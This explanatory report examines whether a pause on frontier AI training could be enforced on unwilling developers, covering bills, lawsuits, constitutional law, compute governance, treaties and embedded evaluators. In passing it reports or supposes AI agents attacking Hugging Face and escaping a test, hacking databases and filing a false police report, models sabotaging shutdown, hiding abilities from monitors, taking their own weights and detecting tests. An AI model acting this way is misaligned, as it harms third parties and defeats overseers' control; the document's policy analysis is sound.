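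The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies only if the developer also operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic would easily qualify, but the bill would not cover a new company that had spent $5 billion training a model and not yet sold it, however dangerous the model was. The secretary could revise these definitions each year.

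Four kinds of incident could trigger an order. In the first three, the model sabotages a lawful attempt to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. This would include obtaining its own weights without permission.

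None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception makes sense because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment, but it might also cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured when the agents broke out of it, and OpenAI could argue that it didn't. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment but doesn't define "other structured testing", so a dispute over the incident might depend on what that phrase means.

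The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no limit on how long it can last. A developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and the request is denied if there is no answer. The request does not suspend the order. The developer may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That is about a sixth of the lowest estimate of what Anthropic has promised to pay each year for computing power. A company that believed it was about to win the whole market might pay rather than obey. But the attorney general could also seek a court order, and executives who defied that order could be jailed for contempt.

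The bill does not mention training runs, but it might still affect some of them, because a developer has to run a model to do reinforcement learning on it. An order to stop running the model would therefore stop that stage of training. It would also prevent the developer's staff from using the model to write code for its successor, but not from pretraining a new model.

### Proposals that would reach training

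The bill from Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence targets development, so it would cover training. The difficulty of telling whether a training run will produce superintelligence is legal as well as technical, because courts can strike down a law with criminal penalties if an ordinary person could not tell what it prohibits. A limit based on "superintelligence" would cover the right models but might be too vague to enforce. Using a limit on computing power instead would make the law clear enough, though it might cover the wrong models.

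Under Amodei's proposal, officials could block a training run before it produced anything, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The wait would be easier to impose than a ban because the developer would not normally have to prove anything at the end, but it could end before the danger was resolved.

One of the developers proposed these measures, so it is slightly odd to discuss them as orders against the developers' will. In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei has since extended the idea to training. He is offering to consent to a system that could overrule a developer's later refusal. Similarly, a drug company may support having a regulator and still be furious when the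 regulator rejects its drug.

| Measure | Status | Power over release or use | Power over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Ended 30 June 2026 | Blocked foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | None, except over foreign staff |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary early access for the government | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Restriction or withdrawal within the EU | None before a model reaches the market |
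| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Shutdown after a serious incident | Only where training means running the affected model |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Bill | Ban on superintelligence | Ban on developing superintelligence |
| Amodei's proposal | No bill needed to support it yet | Officials could block release or internal use | Officials could block a run before it starts |

Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and many of them want to regulate AI. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. He has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has expressed some openness to further safeguards, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Congress could therefore impose a pause before January 2029 without OpenAI's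 consent, but only with Trump's agreement or a great many Republican votes.

### Speech, property and fair procedure

A developer could ask the courts to strike down a statute ordering a pause, for example by arguing that a model is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code. The case concerned a professor who wanted to publish encryption programs on his website despite export controls.

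The argument that code is speech works better against limits on publishing a model than against limits on training one. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A limit on training would target function even more clearly, since a training run is a computation on a company's own machines and communicates nothing to the public while it lasts. Courts would be more likely to strike down a ban on publishing weights or on answering certain questions.

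Developers might also argue that a stop took their property without fair procedure. The Constitution normally entitles them to a hearing, but not always beforehand. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The appeal process in the AI Kill Switch Act looks similar. The letter to Anthropic would be harder to defend on this ground, since Lutnick gave no reasons and the company had to guess what to fix.

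The government must also pay compensation when it takes private property. Developers would still own their chips during a pause, but they could argue that idle chips are worth nothing to them. The closest precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while officials wrote a plan. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as an automatic taking. It told judges to weigh the circumstances, and suggested that they be especially sceptical of a moratorium longer than a year.

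A six-month pause should pass that test quite easily, because the developers could still use their chips to run existing models for paying customers. If they sued and won, the usual remedy would be compensation, so the pause could continue. The compensation might be large, since half a year of Anthropic's computing commitments is $22–32 billion, based on the Wall Street Journal's figures. An indefinite ban would give the developers a stronger claim, because they could argue they had built whole data centres for work they might never be allowed to do.

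A government also has a weaker case when it singles out one company. The Cato Institute argued that if the administration thought the June restrictions lawful and necessary, it should have applied them to other laboratories' models too. Some people suspected the administration of a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

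Judges have disagreed about the earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for public criticism and faced no credible threat. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. The case is about what the military may buy, so it has limited relevance to training, but it suggests that when a developer challenges a security order, the outcome could depend on which judges hear the case. A statute that applied to every developer above a stated threshold would avoid most of the argument about motive.

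### The lawsuit to freeze development

Courts can also stop a company at the request of private citizens. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (named in the complaint as SpaceX Super Intelligence) in a state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to freeze the development of more advanced models, which Congress has not done.

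The non-profits' claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. It lets a plaintiff ask a judge to stop a business from breaking a rule found elsewhere in the law. Here, that rule comes from public nuisance law, which covers interference with the health or property of a whole community, traditionally illustrated by a factory that poisons a town's river. The non-profits say the companies are endangering the public in a similar way, through attacks that have already happened and the risk of worse ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

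The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with five incidents from 2026. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In the others, AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs then quote the companies' leaders at length. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk has compared AI development to "summoning the demon". A Google DeepMind paper says that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

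Courts have not been receptive to lawsuits that seek to prevent the end of the world. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the plaintiff feared might destroy the Earth. The judges considered his fear too speculative. The physicists who ran the collider had said it was safe, whereas plaintiffs suing AI developers can point out that the defendants share their fears.

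The quotations from Altman and Musk are weaker evidence than they look, because neither man was speaking for the company he now runs. Altman said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Musk's remark about the demon dates from 2014. Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence because it is a recent formal statement by the company itself. Anthropic warned investors there that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. If judges start to treat such warnings as confessions, however, companies may stop giving them.

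### What the plaintiffs would have to show

The non-profits first need standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, California has allowed private plaintiffs to use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. According to Boston 25 News, these plaintiffs say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided the organisation did not spend the money on the lawsuit itself. Federal courts have become much stricter about accepting such losses, which may be one reason the plaintiffs chose a state court.

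The plaintiffs must then prove their case against each company. All five incidents in the complaint's opening paragraph involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they do little to support the case against Meta. The incidents also caused less financial damage and fewer deaths than the plaintiffs fear in the future. Judges can act to prevent future harm, but usually only when it is likely. Read literally, that means a chance above 50%, so a 25% chance of disaster would not qualify. But it would be absurd to make a court wait for the odds of human extinction to pass 50%. A judge could reasonably demand less certainty when the harm is so large, though there is hardly any precedent for how much less.

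The remedy, an injunction, may be the greatest obstacle. In Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Phil Aroneanu, founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, calls for a freeze "until the technology is under control" and Americans have a say in its future. An injunction has to be clear enough that a company knows when it is violating the order. Someone would have to decide which models count as more advanced, what "under control" means and how to test for it. A judge could appoint experts to help, but would in effect be writing the law that Congress has not passed. California judges may decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would draw them into complicated economic policy, and the companies will surely ask them to decline.

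An order would bind only the five defendants. They could argue that a freeze would not protect Californians, and might leave them worse off, if Chinese developers carried on. The plaintiffs could answer that a factory has no right to keep polluting a river just because another factory upstream pollutes it too.

Judges have stopped scientific work without the scientists' agreement before, but on a narrower basis. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a University of California experiment that would have released genetically modified bacteria into a potato field. An appeals court upheld the decision the following year in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, because officials had not properly studied the environmental risks before approving the experiment. The judges were enforcing a specific duty that Congress had imposed on a government agency, and the experiment could go ahead once the agency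 had studied those risks properly. The AI plaintiffs have no comparable statute to enforce.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That order would be easier to grant than one that required the judge to decide when AI is safe, because the judge could enforce it by checking whether the overseer was in place. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times.

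OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would work with Florida on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause gave the judge a sensible reason not to hurry, but it ended on 1 October. If OpenAI can restart whenever it is satisfied with its own safeguards, Florida can fairly say that it still needs an order.

In October, eight more states sued OpenAI in courts around the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. No one can currently ensure that, so the order would in effect be an indefinite ban.

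Consumer protection laws generally allow a state attorney general to sue on the public's behalf, so the states do not share the non-profits' problem with standing. Their difficulty is matching the remedy to the injury. If ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to harm himself, a judge can order OpenAI to change ChatGPT or warn parents, but that injury is a much less obvious reason to forbid OpenAI to automate its research. For that, the states would need separate evidence that self-improving models threaten their residents.

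A settlement could avoid this difficulty. OpenAI might accept an outside monitor, or even a delay before it used a new model in its research, in exchange for an end to the cases. A court could then enforce those terms like any other order. This kind of agreement is called a consent decree, and judges supervised the American telephone industry for more than a decade under one with AT&T. A judge cannot impose a consent decree on a company that has not agreed to it.

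## Whether a pause could be enforced on developers who object

Unlike a consent decree, an ordinary order to stop does not need the company's agreement. Officials who issue one still have to find out whether the company is obeying it and need a way to respond if it isn't. How much of this they can do without the company's help depends on which input to frontier AI development they try to control.

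### Chips, buildings and electricity

To enforce a pause on developers who object, governments could most easily withhold chips that have not been delivered yet. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers train on, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Governments with authority over these three companies could cut off a developer's future supply without involving the developer. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese rivals ran short of chips, but American developers depend on the same supply.

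Chips already in use are harder to control, because no government has a full list of who owns them and a small number is easy to hide. But frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips working together, which requires a great deal of power. Epoch AI, a research group, ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, or about as much as more than 700,000 average American homes use (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*).

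Nobody can run a site like that in secret. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, flew a thermal camera over Musk's first Colossus data centre in Memphis and counted 33 gas turbines running, after the city's mayor had said only 15 were. A government with satellites could detect at least as much.

It is much harder to tell what the computers inside are doing. Training a new model and answering customers' questions both keep the chips busy, and they look much the same from the air. Officials could cut off the electricity and fuel. That would stop training even if the developer objected, but it would also cut off everyone who uses the data centre's existing models. Stopping only the training would take more cooperation, because officials would need the developer's records, monitoring built into the chips, or inspectors in the building.

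Algorithms are harder to control than chips because they are ideas and code. A researcher can take one to a new job without carrying anything, and no supplier can refuse to deliver it. The people who think of them are easier to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A government could list most of them, but it would not know from the list what they were working on.

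### The argument that enforcement needs consent

People who think a pause needs the developers' consent in practice can point to several obstacles to enforcement. Regulators learn what a model can do mainly from the company that made it. Staff who dislike an order to pause can carry it out slowly, or move to a country that hasn't issued one. Better algorithms let people train an equally capable model on less hardware, so controls on chips become less effective every year. Developers in other countries will also carry on. On this view, an enforced pause would mostly hold back the developers who honestly complied with it.

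Any one of these problems could defeat a pause, but some would take longer than others to do it, and some affect only certain kinds of rule. For example, a regulator can enforce a limit on computing power just by counting operations, without knowing how capable a model is. It would need to know how capable the model is to enforce a rule like Amodei's, which would make a developer wait before using a model much more capable than its predecessors.

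### What outsiders can find out

A government can compel developers to provide information. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require access to a model so that independent experts can test it.

Tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. While only the developer's staff are using it, a misaligned model might also sabotage its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which outsiders cannot learn by questioning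 the model. Some models can tell when somebody is testing them, which makes their good behaviour less informative.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve these problems by working inside the company. METR tried something similar early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

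Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

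Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture, which works through its AI business Faculty, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluations. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business.

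OpenAI's programme is narrower, although Altman had promised the same kind of access as Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developer's intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

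| Evaluator | Team and length of stay | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Its own conclusions, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports, with redactions; remarks by staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can prove them independently |
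| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | A report with redactions, and no results about models OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further requests, but Transluce can publish a list of the refusals. Transluce can also give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which can halt a release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to describe its own limits as essential.

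Other safety researchers were less impressed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule would probably deter employees from reporting anything embarrassing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

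Developers let these evaluators in voluntarily, so the evaluators' experience is weak evidence about what a developer would reveal if it opposed a pause. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, even while promising openness. But METR's access at Anthropic began within about five weeks of Amodei's essay, so the practical obstacles to letting inspectors in are evidently small. A law could require every developer to do what Anthropic has volunteered to do, and regulators would then depend much less on a developer's own account of its models. They might still miss things, because an unwilling employee can answer truthfully and leave out whatever the inspector didn't know to ask about.

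### Staff who stall, report or leave

An order that only requires employees to stop gives those who oppose it much less scope for delay than one that requires them to find out whether a model is safe. They could test a model half-heartedly or take months over a safety report, and an inspector would struggle to prove that they were doing it on purpose. Stopping a training run cannot be done partially, because the chips are either working on it or not.

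A developer that secretly continued during a pause would have to trust its staff not to report it. Suppose a hidden project needs 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With only 20 people, it falls to about 18%. These figures are somewhat too high, since a company would choose loyal people for secret work. Still, large projects are hard to conceal, and anything that lets a small team do the same work makes enforcement harder.

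Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward if they can keep their jobs. SB 53 prohibits large developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic risk, but recent events at OpenAI may not reassure them. The company fired three safety employees, who later said they were worried that it was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. A colleague with a complaint might conclude that OpenAI was punishing the three, although these facts don't show that it was.

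Emigration is a more serious threat over years than over months. A researcher who emigrates takes knowledge but no chips, and needs an employer who has them. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs where they could continue their work. During a pause in the United States, a comparable offer would have to come from abroad. The largest American-backed projects overseas, such as the one OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, use chips that need a US export licence, so the US government could make the licence conditional on observing the pause.

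Governments can also, to some extent, restrict what their citizens do abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department prohibited Americans, wherever they lived, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Measures like these would not affect a foreign researcher who went home, and frontier laboratories in the United States employ many foreigners.

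### Limits built into the hardware

If people are hard to supervise, a government could try to have the hardware block prohibited work. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call their version a "Compute Pause Button". Most of them were independent researchers, and one founded the campaign group PauseAI.

Their trigger is the number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and one ceiling they mention is 10^25 FLOP. They chose computing power because an official can measure it and act before the model exists, whereas tests for dangerous abilities can miss a danger nobody thought of. This partly answers the complaint that regulators rely on developers to tell them what a model can do.

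The scheme controls computing power in three ways. The most ambitious is to change the chips. A chip could count its operations and stop at a limit, or work only while the authorities kept renewing its licence. Manufacturers could also restrict which other chips it can connect to at high speed, so that nobody could combine small clusters into a huge one. They could lock it so that it runs only approved models. The second method is to trace chips from the factory to the data centre with a global register, and to make sellers check who their customers are, as banks do. The third is for governments to limit how many chips manufacturers produce and where they export them.

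Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the whole system to income tax. Tax law sets what people owe, employers withhold the money before workers can spend it, and auditors later look for people who cheated. In the same way, officials would set a ceiling, the hardware or the licence would block most violations, and inspections would catch the rest. Without inspections, somebody would find a way around the hardware or licence controls.

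The scheme's weakness is that much of it does not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that several mechanisms, especially the changes to hardware, are not ready to use. New chips also would not solve the problem of old ones. Scher and colleagues note that an owner could decline to install updated software on a chip, and that an inspector who doesn't know where the chip is can do nothing about it. A pause in the next few years would therefore have to rely on registers and inspectors.

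A fixed ceiling also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise it, lowering it whenever a model matched the previous best performance with less computing power. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its thresholds without a full vote in parliament. But the panel would have to know how much computing power each new model had used, and developers would have a reason to keep their most efficient methods secret. The panel would therefore need the developers' cooperation, unless inspectors could read their training records.

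### A treaty that limits research as well

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the stricter of the two schemes. They think superintelligence could well cause human extinction, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until alignment is solved, which may take decades. Their proposal is therefore a ban by the definitions used in this debate.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China, with both on its executive council. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone could download in 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous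 model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce this, the coalition would locate and supervise the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity data, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored data centre. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips to confirm that the owners were running old models and not training new ones. The coalition would work on building tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips so that it could send fewer inspectors.

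The 16-chip limit makes sense given the limits on training. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. They would use about as much electricity as 20 homes, so nobody would notice them from a satellite, but they could do very little that the treaty prohibits. Colossus 2, if it held H100s, could pass the upper limit in less than half an hour.

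These margins shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power required to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 after a little over four years, and a developer could legally train it with permission. After about five years, a developer could secretly train it in a year on 16 chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

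The proposed solution is for members to prohibit research on more capable general AI and on anything that would help people evade monitoring, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Investigators would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They would also check that developers used only approved methods during permitted training runs, because a new technique would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they compare these restrictions to the existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

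The ban on research is probably the hardest part to enforce. Mathematicians can work without a laboratory, and it is hard to distinguish a better algorithm for speech recognition from a better general-purpose algorithm. The plan also relies on having few people to monitor. In Anthropic's April experiment, a team of AI agents made more progress on a research question than two human researchers did. If models can do the banned research, interviewing human researchers will uncover less of it. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can largely automate its own development, governments would have to control training and also how people use existing models, which would be more intrusive. This is their main reason for wanting to stop early.

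Algorithmic progress matters much less for a short pause. Over six months, at the same rate, the computing power required for a given model would fall by a factor of about 1.7. That would barely affect a limit aimed at the largest data centres, so a government could enforce a six-month pause without restricting what anyone studies. However, developers could use the better algorithms when the pause ended and recover some of the lost time.

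If a country broke the treaty openly, or a state outside it tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. After that, members could use any other means they had to disrupt the project, as states have done against weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues accept that this could fail, and that leaders might then have to choose between tolerating a secret project and building superintelligence themselves. They also concede that their plan would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think the current race is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Even people who doubt the extinction argument can use the plan to estimate the great effort that decades of enforcement would take.

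### Whether China would stop

China is the main obstacle to relying on enforcement in the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody made others join, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. On those figures, the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead, but a long pause would require China to pause too.

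The United States can slow Chinese AI developers without China's consent. Its export controls help maintain the democracies' lead in computing power, which Anthropic describes as substantial. The controls don't stop Chinese developers, because China makes some of its own chips and the United States allows licensed sales of some Nvidia processors, including the H200. They also make a treaty harder to negotiate, because a government that is trying to deny China chips to stay ahead will have trouble persuading it that a joint pause doesn't have the same aim.

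Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to regular talks on AI at their September summit in Washington. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise differ little. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

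Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement.

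None of these agreements limits training. An incident channel could make a pause easier to arrange later, but a country can warn another about an accident and keep building AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research. That would be the first part of the dialogue directly relevant to a pause.

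China's government has been more willing than Trump's to talk about global rules. In 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks, and Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, but neither proposed slowing down. Chinese companies have said less, except for Zhipu AI, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The signatories promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below an acceptable threshold. Zhipu has therefore agreed to about the same as its American competitors, though each company sets its own threshold.

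Objections from Chinese developers such as Zhipu or DeepSeek may not matter much. In 2021 Chinese regulators stopped approving new video games for about eight months, and one of the world's largest games industries had to wait. The Chinese government could presumably order AI developers to stop too, and would have less trouble with the courts than an American president. A long pause therefore requires the consent of Beijing and Washington, and neither is offering it. According to VOA, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

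A pause would be harder to enforce without the consent of states than without the consent of companies. Congress can bind OpenAI without its agreement, but no legislature can bind both China and the United States. Each country would have to accept a treaty and could later leave it, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. On the council that Scher and colleagues propose, both countries would be veto players in Tsebelis's sense, while developers would have no seat.

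People also disagree about which states to include. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei's plan for coordination among democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale he describes. It calls for the United Nations to negotiate verification measures designed for periods of low trust. A UN process would be slower and would give more countries a chance to obstruct it. But if Scher and colleagues are right that other countries could catch up within a few years, a treaty between two countries would eventually have to deal with the rest.

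### Cooperation that cannot be compelled

A government can force a developer within its territory to do anything that an inspector can check, including handing over training records, admitting evaluators, registering its chips and leaving them idle. Idle chips can't train a model, even if the developer resents the order. These powers cover most of what is needed to enforce a pause of about six months on the largest training runs, so in practice such a pause probably doesn't require developers' consent. The government would have to be determined and have its inspectors in place before the pause began.

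Enforcement also depends on cooperation that nobody can obtain by force. Inspectors cannot make an engineer mention a flaw the inspectors don't know about, or stop a mathematician from thinking about a better algorithm. A government can only persuade or pressure another nuclear power into joining. The longer the pause has to last, the more it depends on engineers disclosing flaws, researchers holding back, and other nuclear powers taking part.

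Most people who want a pause also want researchers to use the time to make AI safe. The people best qualified for that work are largely the ones a pause would stop from building frontier AI. A government can pay them to study alignment, and many would be glad to, but it cannot make a reluctant researcher have a good idea. If a pause is supposed to last until someone solves alignment, its length will depend partly on how willingly these researchers work on it.

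## What AI researchers say about a pause and how much their objections prove

Many of these researchers already want somebody to have the power to slow AI down. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than people could understand or control them. Society might then need more time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow them all down together.

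The signatories' only request was that the US government "support an international effort" to create the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but some accounts implied that they had. Gold's CNN report (2026) was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In September, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, wrote in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) of employees asking Washington to back an international slowdown.

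### Who signed

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, which then had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Anyone can look up the 867 named signatories, but outsiders have to trust the organisers about the 267 who signed anonymously.

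Notebookcheck reported that the total had reached 1,293 signatures by Thursday 30 July. Eight weeks later, Landemore and Tang put it at "more than 1,300", so most signatories seem to have signed within three days.

Some of the signatories run their companies' research. Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two co-founders of OpenAI who have since left, also signed. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, had objected to the 2025 statement on superintelligence but signed this one. He said it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down.

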